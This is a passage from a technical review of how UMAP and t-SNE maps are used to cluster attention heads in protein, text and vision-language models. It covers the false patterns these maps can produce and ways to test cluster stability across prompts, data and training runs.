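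The dots also need starting positions. McInnes and colleagues use a spectral layout, which takes the coordinates from eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network, so strongly linked heads start near each other. UMAP can also start from random positions, but the result then takes longer to settle and varies more. Islam and Fleischer made the clusters more consistent under random starts by changing the formula for the pull. Even with a spectral start, two runs can give different maps because UMAP chooses links and dots at random. The axes have no meaning of their own, unlike those of principal component analysis, which are the directions along which the original data vary most.

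McInnes and colleagues designed UMAP for large data sets. It mapped MNIST in 87 seconds, compared with 292 and 1,450 seconds for the two versions of t-SNE they tested. Sets of attention heads are much smaller, with 144 in BERT's base version and 384 in BERT-large. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 points, because UMAP's approximations can then give poor layouts.

One of those shortcuts is an approximate search for neighbours, which researchers can easily avoid because 149 heads have only 11,026 distances between them. The random pushes are harder to avoid. They rely on the assumption that a dot chosen at random is not a neighbour of the dot being pushed. If each dot has 15 neighbours, this is wrong about once in 4,700 picks among 70,000 images but about once in ten among 149 heads, so UMAP regularly pushes a head away from its own neighbours.

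### Two maps of protein models

*Induction Meets Biology* has the clearest published example of the whole procedure, with one map for each of two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Each dot is a head, and its colour shows its cluster. The researchers hid one amino acid in a repeated stretch of a protein and identified the heads that each model relied on to fill the gap. They kept the heads that appeared in at least four of five runs of this search, so the maps show only 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of the 648 in ESM-C. A map of all the heads could look quite different.

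The paper's main text lists seven features for each head. The appendix, which gives the exact definitions, has nine, because it splits a head's contribution to the prediction into two numbers and adds a measure of context sensitivity. The researchers averaged each feature over about 3,000 proteins with approximate repeats. These are the averages for the three clusters that k-means found in ESM-3:

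| Feature | What it measures | Fixed offset (99) | Amino-acid bias (43) | Induction (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score | matching and copying between the two repeats | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Relative position | how constant the distance to the most-attended token is | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Amino-acid bias | how far attention departs from the amino acids' natural frequencies | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
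| Repeat focus | how much sharper attention is from tokens inside repeats | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Boundary attention | attention to the start and end markers | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Attention entropy | how widely attention spreads | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Context sensitivity | how much attention changes when one repeat is altered | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Residual contribution | size of the head's output relative to its layer's total | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
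| Vocabulary entropy | how widely the head's output spreads over possible predictions | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The seven induction heads are easy to separate because they differ from the rest on several features at once. But three of the nine features (induction score, repeat focus and context sensitivity) are affected by how a head treats the repeats. Euclidean distance counts each of the three separately, so the choice of features is part of the reason these heads are far from the others.

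The position feature has the opposite effect and merges heads that behave differently. For each token, the researchers found the token it attends to most and divided the distance between them by the protein's length. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of these distances. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends seven tokens ahead both score 1, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on the average distance. A head whose distances have a standard deviation of about 5 tokens in a protein of 200 still scores 0.975. The cluster of 99 may therefore include many heads that attend to nearby tokens but not at a fixed distance.

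The cluster of amino-acid heads isn't uniform either. In ESM-3, 13 of the cluster's 43 heads have an unusually high repeat focus, compared with 3 of 28 in ESM-C. These heads don't have their own cluster because there are only three clusters. The researchers suggest that ESM-3 may be more sensitive to repeats because its training included descriptions of proteins' functions.

The researchers clustered the heads by running k-means on the standardised features. They then used UMAP only to draw the heads on a map, colouring each dot by its cluster. If the colours had been scattered across the map, that would have been a warning. Solid patches of colour are weaker evidence than they look, because both methods place heads with similar features together.

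### What 15 neighbours means for a group of seven

The induction cluster in ESM-3 has only seven heads, so each head has six others in its cluster. UMAP uses 15 neighbours per head by default, so at least nine of each induction head's neighbours must come from the other two clusters.

Whether those outside links matter depends on their weights, which must add up to log₂ 15 = 3.91 for each head. Take an induction head whose six companions are at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, and suppose that its nine other neighbours are all at the same distance:

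| Distance to the nine outsiders | Share of the head's total weight that goes to them |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 26% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3% |

A group of seven heads can stay separate on the map if the gap around it is wide compared with its own size. If the gap is narrow, a quarter of the pull on each head comes from heads outside the group, and the group may look like the edge of a larger clump.

Setting the number of neighbours to 5 would change this, because each of the seven heads could then have all five of its neighbours within the group. If none of the seven were a neighbour of any head outside the group either, no links would connect the group to the rest of the map, and only its starting position and random pushes would determine where it sits. The same seven heads could look like an outgrowth on one map and a separate group on another, without any change in the data.

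The 12 induction heads in ESM-C are less affected by links to outside heads, since each has 11 other heads in its group and needs only four neighbours from outside it. To find a cluster of two or three heads, such as the two induction heads that four algorithms picked out in a small language model, a researcher would have to rely on the original distances between heads rather than the map.

### A text model with heads as dots

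In *The Topological BERT*, Perez and Reinauer (2022) trained BERT further on classification tasks, then used UMAP to map all 144 of its heads. They took sentences from a test of grammatical acceptability and drew separate maps for each one instead of averaging over many.

To build a head's signature, they treat the tokens of the sentence as points in a network, with a short connection between two tokens if one attends strongly to the other. The length can be, for example, 1 minus the larger of the attention weights in the two directions. They then add the connections from shortest to longest and record the lengths at which separate pieces of the network join. The distance between two heads is the smallest total change that would turn one head's record into the other's. Other versions of the signature also record when loops and cavities form.

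Perez and Reinauer coloured each dot by whether its attention pattern looked diagonal, vertical, both or neither. In most of the maps the colours were spread evenly, so heads with similar-looking patterns didn't group together.

The signature itself probably explains much of this. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the previous token joins the tokens in a chain, while one that puts nearly all its attention on a sink joins them in a star. The connections are very short in both cases, so the pieces join at a length close to 0 and the two heads have almost the same record. This method can therefore hardly tell them apart, even though a person would easily see that one pattern is a diagonal line and the other is a vertical stripe.

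Even so, a small group of heads kept appearing in the same cluster. Perez and Reinauer circled a cluster of 23 heads on the map for one sentence and a cluster of 30 on the map for another, and the two clusters shared 20 heads. Unrelated clusters of those sizes would share about 5. On a third sentence, the circled cluster had 59 heads and included all 23 from the first, where chance would give about 9. They saw similar overlaps for many other sentences and concluded that BERT's heads specialise.

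The overlap is much too large to be an accident, so these heads have something in common in how they connect the tokens. Perez and Reinauer looked for a feature that the heads in the cluster shared but found none, so it remains unclear what they have in common.

*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* also places the heads of larger language models in a common space. Its interactive tools let a user explore this space, look up heads with similar patterns and see where known classes of heads fall.

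### Tokens as dots and heads as coordinates

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of heads and tokens. Each dot on its maps is a token in its context, and each of the model's 16 heads supplies one of the coordinates that UMAP uses to place the dot. Two dots are close if the heads respond to those two tokens in similar ways. The model is the two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks that was earlier used to compare four clustering algorithms. The maps show 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, emails and court opinions.

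The coordinates are susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how closely a head's importance to the model as a whole goes together with its effect on one particular prediction. For a head C and a token y that follows the context x, it is

χ = −Cov( φ, ℓ − L )

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. L is the average loss over all text, ℓ is the loss on this one token, and φ is the rise in L when only the weights of head C change. The covariance is over many small random changes to the weights, with harmful changes less likely than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues estimated it from four sampling chains of 100 draws each.

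In a simplified example, three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On one token, the same changes make ℓ − L equal to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Damage to the head worsens this prediction more than predictions in general, which suggests that the head helps to produce it. Wang and colleagues say that such a head expresses the token. A positive susceptibility means that damage to the head tends to make the token relatively more likely, so the head was suppressing it.

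Susceptibilities are closely related to the local learning coefficient, the estimate of a head's complexity that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used for clustering. A susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which that coefficient would change if the token became slightly more common after that context.

At the end of training, the map is a long, thin shape that the researchers call the rainbow serpent, because different kinds of token form coloured bands along it. Its length reflects a single direction in the data, the first principal component, which runs from tokens that nearly all the heads express to tokens that nearly all of them suppress. This component accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 of training and 95.19% at the end, after 49,900 steps. The second component accounted for 2.62% at the end.

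The serpent changed during training while the model's induction heads were forming, a stage researchers had already studied in this model. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent grew thicker, and tokens that complete a repeated phrase moved to one side of it, opposite the tokens that end words.

Space and line-break tokens that follow other such tokens formed another new structure, a "spacing fin" on the serpent's back. Tokens with more spaces before them were generally further out, and a few followed hundreds of spaces. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has some way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they can't fully explain how it works.

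### Why the researchers trusted the picture

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can distort large distances and differences in density. They limited their claims to large features that depend on which tokens are near each other, and they redrew the maps with many settings. The published maps use 45 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.1. They tried from 15 neighbours up to the equivalent of 8,000 (1,000 neighbours on an eighth of the data) and kept only features that appeared every time. Changing min_dist between 0 and 0.5 made little difference.

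That is a wide range, but even 8,000 neighbours are only 3% of 260,000 tokens. UMAP's default of 15 neighbours is already 10% of the 149 heads in ESM-3. On a map of heads, this kind of check can cover only a much narrower range, because a neighbourhood soon includes most of the heads in the model.

They also measured the main features without UMAP. Among tokens that complete repeated phrases, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, which supports the thickening. For the fin, they plotted the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens against the number of spaces before them and found a steady shift. These measurements are more convincing than the redrawn maps because they don't depend on UMAP. However, the fin measurement only supports a gradual change with the number of spaces. It doesn't establish that the fin is a distinct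 body of tokens.

The fin also shows how UMAP can enlarge small differences. In a plot of the first three principal components, the fin can't be distinguished from the rest of the serpent. Those components cover 98.4% of the variance, so the differences that set the fin apart must lie mostly in the remaining 1.6%. UMAP can make them visible because it rescales distances around each token, and the 260,000 tokens are dense enough for small differences to determine which ones are neighbours. Wang and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage over principal component analysis, but a reader can't tell from the map whether a prominent feature reflects 50% of the variance or less than 2%.

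For anyone who wants to group heads, the most important number is probably the 95% of variance explained by the first component. The researchers standardised each head's susceptibilities first, and with 16 standardised coordinates, a first component that large corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.95 between heads. Nearly all the variation in this measurement is shared across heads, so any grouping has to come from the small amount that is left.

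Some of that part does separate the heads sensibly. Each principal component gives every head a number, and in the second component the numbers for previous-token, current-token and induction heads stand out from those of the other heads in their layers. But this separation comes from the component's numbers, not the map.

Three more copies of the model, trained from different starting weights, produced serpents with much the same bands and a spacing fin, although the fin developed differently in two of them. Different heads were responsible for induction, such as heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in the first copy and head 0 in the second copy. The maps can still look alike because Euclidean distance doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. If two heads exchanged all their susceptibilities, every distance between tokens, and therefore the map, would stay the same.

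## False patterns in UMAP maps and how to test for them

A UMAP map of attention heads can show groups that don't exist in the signatures, and it can also hide real ones. Most of these artefacts come from identifiable steps in the algorithm, so a reader can predict which parts of a map to distrust.

### Where the false patterns come from

UMAP tends to draw clumps tighter than the data justify. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) showed this in *On UMAP's true loss function* by sampling 1,000 points uniformly from a flat ring and using UMAP to map them into two dimensions. The points were already two-dimensional and UMAP started from their original positions, so a correct map required no changes. UMAP still squeezed the band of the ring almost to a line.

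The cause is the random sampling of pushes. In the published formula, every unlinked pair of dots repels with a weight of 1. The software pushes a dot away from only a few random others each time it pulls a link, so the average repulsion between two dots has a weight of roughly

r = m log₂(k) / n

where m is the number of pushes per pull (5 by default), k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of points. With 15 neighbours, r is 0.13 for 149 heads and 0.0003 for the 70,000 images of MNIST. A link of weight w then fits best where q = w / (w + r), instead of where q = w, and this brings its dots much closer together:

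| Link weight | Ideal distance, published formula | Ideal distance, 149 heads | Ideal distance, 70,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 2.05 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

With 70,000 points, UMAP pulls every linked pair of dots almost together, however weak the link. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by inverting the link weights for gene measurements from the worm *C. elegans*, which left the map looking much the same. With 149 heads, the weights still make some difference, so a map of heads should be less contracted than maps of large data sets. Restoring the full repulsion isn't a remedy, because *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that the published formula repels too strongly in practice.

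Tight clumps also help to explain how UMAP can split a continuum into separate islands. Suppose heads range gradually from pure sink to pure content, but by chance few fall in one part of the range. Few links cross that part, so the heads on each side contract into their own clump and a gap opens between them. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, saw this with the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. UMAP never recovered the sheet, and at some settings for the number of neighbours it broke the sheet into islands.

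*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) treats such breaks as discontinuities, places where a tiny change in a point's data would move its dot a long way. Some discontinuities break a uniform shape into pieces. Others separate clusters that are connected in the data, which can hide intermediate cases. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster on a map of human genotypes, instead of between the two. A head that combines two behaviours could likewise be placed inside one group, which would make the groups look purer than they are.

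The distance between islands means very little, since UMAP's penalty barely changes once a gap is wide. Islam and Fleischer moved the islands on an MNIST map further apart just by adding a small constant to the repulsion. In mouse embryo data, Chari and Pachter picked out groups of three to eight cells in which every cell was the same distance from every other. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but both kinds were equally scattered on the UMAP map.

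The size of an island doesn't show how similar its points are, because UMAP rescales distances around each point. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) illustrates this with two round clusters, one dense and one sparse, that have the same number of points and look about the same size on the map. Similarly, a set of nearly identical previous-token heads could look as spread out as a group of heads with little in common. A simple fix is to colour each dot by its average distance to its neighbours in the original data.

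The layout also depends on where the dots start. The pull between two linked dots fades with distance, so two halves of a group that start far apart may stay apart. Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP on MNIST 100 times with the dots starting from principal components and 100 times with them starting at random. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled the maps to match and measured the remaining difference as the Procrustes distance, which is 0 for identical maps. The average was 0.13 for the principal component starts and 0.78 for the random starts.

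### What is proved for t-SNE and observed for UMAP

The strongest mathematical results are about t-SNE, a method related to UMAP that Guan and colleagues used for BERT-large. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE map can have perfectly separated clusters even when the data has almost no separation.

The proof rests on how t-SNE turns distances into weights:

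p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of each t-SNE weight by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The weights therefore stay the same, and so does the set of maps t-SNE can produce.

If two groups of heads have a distance of 1 within each group and 3 between groups, the silhouette is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67, a clear separation. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108. The distances are then 10 and 10.39, and the silhouette falls to 0.04, yet the original and altered data have identical t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues proved that every data set has such an "impostor", with its clusters weakened to any chosen degree.

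Their second theorem is that, conversely, any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points can come from two data sets whose distances differ by as little as you like. The proof again uses points that are all nearly the same distance apart. A third theorem limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points. On any finished t-SNE map with many points, the gap between one dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide), no matter how extreme the outlier was in the data. In practice the gaps were much smaller. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart.

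Bergam and colleagues proved nothing about UMAP, but they ran some of the same experiments on it. UMAP drew much the same clusters for 2,638 blood cells and for their impostor, although the clusters changed position. For 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of 1% or less produced completely different maps. "Poison points" are placed at the centre of the data, where in high dimensions they become the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. A single poison point destroyed two clear clusters on a t-SNE map. The effect on UMAP was weaker and more varied, and it usually took several poison points to change the shape of the clusters much.

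The similarity to t-SNE isn't surprising, because UMAP's weights also have an invariance. The formula exp(−(d − ρ)/σ) subtracts ρ, the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every plain distance doesn't change the weights. Neighbours at 10.5, 10.8 and 11.2 get the same weights as neighbours at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. This can be useful because noise spread over many dimensions adds a similar amount to every distance, and the subtraction removes it. But it also means a UMAP map can't show how strongly separated its clusters are.

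A typical map of heads has about two hundred points, so the instability matters if the heads are nearly equidistant. This is unlikely when each head's signature is nine numbers, but more plausible when researchers flatten whole attention patterns into lists of thousands of weights. A histogram of the distances between heads would show whether they are nearly equidistant.

### Maps that never change can still be wrong

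Researchers often run UMAP several times and trust whatever reappears. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tested how stable UMAP's maps are across runs, using 31 data sets and the default settings. They made 1,000 maps of each data set with fewer than 100,000 points and fewer maps of the larger ones. Stability varied widely between data sets. On one artificial data set made of circles, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could have counted different numbers of groups.

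In the opposite and more worrying case, UMAP drew denser and sparser patches among points sampled from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters. The patches appeared in the same places nearly every time, and the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map. This is probably because every run used the same points and therefore the same neighbours. Repeating the layout can't average away random clumps in the sample, because they are in the input to every run.

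For the first problem, Nylund and colleagues align the maps and take the median position of each dot. For the second, they change the data slightly before each run by adding noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patches without much effect on the usual quality scores. More noise damaged local detail but often improved the broad layout.

For attention heads, the natural way to change the data is to recalculate the signatures from a different sample of texts. This adds a realistic amount of noise, whereas adding a percentage of noise chosen in advance may not.

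### The dispute over maps of single cells

Biologists routinely use these maps to show thousands of cells described by the activity of thousands of genes, so they have argued about them for longer than interpretability researchers have. Chari and Pachter want biologists to stop using them. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data, and the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on either) was always above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 made whole populations of cells appear or disappear.

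They trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline while roughly preserving distances. An elephant-shaped map scored about as well as UMAP and t-SNE at preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary and that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores and rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues added measures of what the methods do try to preserve:

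| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | Elephant and two principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest dots that are of the same cell type | over 90% | under 62% |
| Ten nearest neighbours kept on the map | 15% to 40% | under 5% |

So a cell's nearest neighbours on a UMAP map are usually cells of the same type, but they usually aren't its nearest neighbours in the original data. The cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured maps that show clusters, but the result was the same on simulated cells with known types.

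Lause and colleagues are right about the elephant. A map that puts cells of the same type together is clearly more informative than one that doesn't, whatever their distance scores. But their evidence comes from data that contain distinct types, and it shows that UMAP finds them. A researcher looking at a new map of heads has to decide whether the visible groups are real, and a method that reliably displays real groups may also display false ones. Cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the maps than in the full data. Lause and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of high-dimensional distances, but the same difference would appear if the maps exaggerated the clusters.

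Although the titles of their papers suggest more disagreement, both sides say that the maps distort distances and advise against calculating anything from map coordinates. De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 that includes Kobak and UMAP's co-inventor McInnes, compare the maps to microscopes, which are good for noticing something unexpected that researchers must then test by other means. They also point out that clustering discards even more information than a map does, since it reduces each point to a single label.

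It is reasonable to use a map to raise hypotheses about heads, but the case is weaker than for cells because a grid of all the distances between 149 heads fits on one page, while a table of 20,000 cells is too large for anyone to read. However, maps of small data sets seem to lose fewer neighbours, as Chari and Pachter found that the losses generally grew with the number of cells.

### Choosing clusters from a map

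Guan and colleagues saw four groups of BERT heads on a t-SNE plot and then ran k-means with k = 4. If a researcher does this and colours the map by cluster, the colours will usually match the visible groups. The match adds very little evidence for those groups, because the researcher chose the number of clusters from the map and both methods used the same signatures.

Chari and Pachter describe a stronger form of the same circularity in biology, where common software uses one neighbour graph for both the clustering and the map, so any mistake in the graph appears in both. Colouring the map by a property that is not part of the signature, such as each head's layer, gives better evidence.

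Clustering the map coordinates is riskier, because the clustering algorithm treats a false gap like a real one. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any clustering of two-dimensional maps. They are more open to clustering after UMAP has reduced the data to between five and ten dimensions (Katzy and colleagues used eight), but say this approach needs more validation.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) looked for groups of examples on which neural networks relied on misleading cues. The clusters that the researchers outlined by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps matched the true groups almost perfectly, while three of the four clustering algorithms did badly, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but also tended to break the largest group into several pieces. The researchers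 could tell that the gaps between these pieces were false because they knew the true groups. Someone mapping attention heads for the first time wouldn't know them, and would be likely to count the pieces as separate kinds of head.

Clustering first and drawing the map afterwards is safer. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) did this with 100 cities, a sample about as small as a set of heads. It found seven clusters in the full data with Ward's linkage and used UMAP only for display and checking. It also repeated the clustering with other reasonable choices. Rounding the features hardly changed the clusters (the adjusted Rand index was 0.97), but recording only whether each land-use pattern was present reduced the index to 0.29. The clusters therefore depended heavily on how the cities were described, even without UMAP.

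### Shuffling the features

One test for false groups is to shuffle each column of the signature table separately, where each row is a head and each column is a feature, and then map the result. Shuffling keeps each feature's values the same but destroys the structure across features, because one head's entropy is now paired with another head's sink mass. If maps of several shuffled tables show islands as distinct as those in the real map, the real islands are poor evidence of groups.

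*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) uses shuffling to judge individual dots, each representing a cell. For each cell, the method lists the map distances to the nearest half of the data twice, ordered once by closeness in the original data and once by closeness on the map. The correlation between the two lists is the cell's reliability score. A cell is "dubious" if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of scores from shuffled data, and "trustworthy" if it is at or above the 95th.

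Xia and colleagues applied this to a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, and found 4.77% of the cells dubious. One type of neuron appeared as two clusters with almost indistinguishable gene activity, and one of these clusters consisted of dubious cells. When they raised t-SNE's neighbourhood setting from 40 to 230, the clusters merged and the share of dubious cells fell to 0.51%. They chose 230 to minimise that share, so the fall was expected, but the similar gene activity independently supports the merger.

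Shuffling removes the correlations between features as well as any clusters, so a real map may differ from the shuffled ones only because the features are correlated, even if the heads don't form groups. The simulated heads described earlier avoid this problem because they keep the correlations.

The second limit is that shuffled data can still form clusters. Suppose half the heads have high sink mass and low entropy, and the other half have the reverse. After shuffling, all four combinations occur, and the map shows four islands instead of two. Islands on a shuffled map don't prove that the original ones were false, so a researcher should also look at a histogram of each feature.

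### Varying the settings and comparing with principal components

Running UMAP with several random seeds tests only the layout, as the ensemble experiments with a normal distribution showed. Changing the number of neighbours, as Wang and colleagues did for their token maps, tests more because it changes the graph. The study of cities used 54 combinations of settings and seeds. For 149 heads, a range of roughly 5 to 50 neighbours would be reasonable. But a real group of seven heads may merge with its surroundings at 50 neighbours, so its disappearance at that setting isn't evidence against it.

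Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful comparison because it projects the points straight onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two heads but never lengthen it. A gap between two groups on the plot therefore also exists in the signatures. However, two groups that overlap on the first two components may be far apart on the third. The share of variance that the two components explain roughly indicates how much the plot leaves out. Even a real gap can be due to chance in a small sample, and Chari and Pachter show that equidistant points can produce apparent structure on PCA plots too.

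### Measuring how many neighbours survive

A single number can show how faithfully a map keeps each head's surroundings. Let N(i) be the k nearest heads to head i in the original data and M(i) the k nearest on the map. The share of neighbours preserved is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

Random placement would give k/(n − 1) on average. With ten neighbours, that is 0.01% for 70,000 images but 6.8% for 149 heads, so small data sets need a correction:

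R_corrected = (R − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

The corrected overlap is 1 for perfect preservation and about 0 for a random map. Across its 54 maps, the study of cities reports a corrected overlap of 0.52 to 0.60 for ten neighbours, so by this formula each city kept about six of its ten. It also reports a trustworthiness of 0.85 to 0.91. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours by their distance in the original data, and a random map scores about 0.5. Most of the false neighbours were therefore fairly close in that data.

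A map can have a high R and still show a false gap. Suppose 100 heads are evenly spaced along a line, each with about five neighbours on either side, and the map cuts the line in the middle but is otherwise perfect. Only the five heads on each side of the cut lose neighbours. The closest head loses 5, the next loses 4, and so on down to 1, for a total of 30 across both sides out of about 1,000. R is 97%, even though the map shows two islands and the data form one continuous line.

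### Going back to the original distances

To find out where a misleading group came from, it helps to separate UMAP's two stages. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, measure the neighbour graph before any dots are placed. A head's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to heads with the same label:

precision = (weight of links to the same group) / (weight of all links)

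The recall of a head's neighbours is the share of the head's group that it is linked to in the graph. No layout can recover a group that is missing from the graph. If a group is clear in the graph but not on the map, the problem is in the layout.

In the earlier example of a group of seven induction heads, 26% of a head's link weight went to heads outside the group when the gap was narrow, so the head's precision was 74% (before UMAP combines the two directions of each link). If the seven heads looked completely isolated on the map, the layout would have exaggerated their separation.

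Average precision, like neighbour preservation, can miss a false cut because the cut affects only the heads beside it. The most direct check is to list the shortest original distances between heads on opposite sides of the gap and compare them with the usual distance between neighbours within each island. If the gap is real, the distances across it are much longer. In the line of 100 heads, the heads on either side of the cut are exactly as close together as any other neighbours.

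## Whether clusters stay the same across prompts, data and training runs

Every cluster of heads comes from running particular texts through a particular trained model. It might change with new samples of the same kind of text, a different kind of text or task, a retrained copy of the model, or a different model. A cluster can stay the same under one of these changes but not another, so researchers need to test each change separately.

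### How to test each kind of change

When the model stays the same, researchers can compare each head with itself. They calculate the heads' signatures twice, cluster each set, and score the agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings. Papamichalis and Ruane averaged the index over cuts into four, six and eight clusters so that their result didn't depend on a single choice of cluster count.

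The adjusted Rand index covers all the heads at once, so it can stay high even when a small cluster disappears. The protein model ESM-3 had clusters of 99, 43 and 7 heads, with the induction heads in the smallest. If new data merged those 7 heads into the cluster of 99, the index would still be 0.87. The Jaccard index between a cluster and its closest match in the new clustering is a better way to follow a single cluster. For the induction heads, it would be 7/106, or 0.07.

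Comparing clusters across retrained copies takes an extra step because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Head 3 of layer 5 in one copy has no special relation to the head with the same number in another. Heads can be paired by the similarity of their attention patterns on the same prompts. Alternatively, each head in the new copy can be assigned to the nearest cluster centre from the old one, and the result compared with the clusters found by running the algorithm on the new copy alone. This second method needs both copies' features to be on the same scale, so both should be standardised with the old copy's means and standard deviations.

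Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the index is 0.60 between clusters from prose and clusters from computer code. If two random halves of the prose agree at 0.62, the kind of text hardly matters, but if they agree at 0.95, it matters a lot. Each change therefore needs a smaller change to compare it with:

| What changes | What to compare | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of texts | clusters from two random halves | perfect agreement |
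| Kind of text or task | clusters from equal-sized samples of each kind | two random halves of one kind |
| Training run | matched heads or cluster centres | one copy on two halves of the texts |
| Model | cluster centres, or the share of heads of each kind | retrained copies of one model |

### New samples of the same text

Averages over hundreds of texts should change little in a new sample, but labels based on them can change more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns each head a role from its attention to the previous token, the start marker and an earlier copy of the current token. With new inputs, 77% to 87% of heads kept their label. A tiny change can switch the label of a head near a cut-off, and would do the same to a head near the boundary between two clusters. The percentages are also not corrected for chance, which would account for much of the agreement if most heads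 have the same role.

Guan and colleagues report a stability of about 96% for BERT-large, but this figure may not measure whether clusters stay the same across texts, because they probably left out heads rather than texts.

### The same model with different pictures and questions

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of sampling noise with other changes. Kadir and Sonntag studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Researchers often look for the model's "visual heads" by ranking heads on how much attention they give to the relevant part of a picture.

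Kadir and Sonntag showed the model strips of six pictures, asked about one of them, and measured each head's attention to that picture. They averaged over 400 strips and kept the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads. They repeated this with every combination of three choices:

- the pictures were comic panels or photographs
- the question gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or described an object ("Find the truck.")
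- the attention came from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer

To measure sampling noise, they split the strips for each setting into random halves 200 times. They compared settings using samples of the same size, 200 strips.

| What changes | Heads on both lists, out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the sample | | 96–99 |
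| Pictures | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Tokens whose attention is measured | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random lists would share about 9 heads, so even the least similar lists have much in common. But sampling noise explains almost none of the differences between settings.

The median of 55 is misleading because none of the four comparisons behind it came close to 55. Changing the type of question left about 36 heads in common when attention was measured from the last token, and 73 to 79 when it was measured from the question's own tokens. The comparisons behind the other median were split in a similar way. Lists from the question and answer tokens shared 70 to 79 heads, while lists from the last token shared only 36 to 51 with either. Much of the instability therefore comes from measuring attention at the last token.

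The choice of pictures mattered least, but this was a mild test because the comics and photographs appeared in the same layout with the same types of question. Switching from novels to computer code would be a larger change.

These figures come from ranked lists, so they don't measure how stable clusters would be. A head can drop off a fixed-length list of 100 because others overtake it, even if its own behaviour hasn't changed. A cluster has no fixed size and usually depends on several statistics.

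A signature depends on which attention rows researchers average, so clusters built from the last token's attention may differ from those built from all tokens' attention. Small groups also need care. In one comparison of head lists from comics and photographs, about 80% to 85% of heads matched when the lists had 40 or more heads, but only about a third matched when they had three to eight.

Researchers can easily mistake the effects of using different prompts or measuring at different tokens for discoveries. Two published methods, one for finding "gaze heads" and the other for "visual retrieval heads", use different questions and measure attention at different tokens. Their top-20 lists for Qwen3-VL-8B had only two heads in common. On seven other models, their top-100 lists had between 25 and 86 heads in common.

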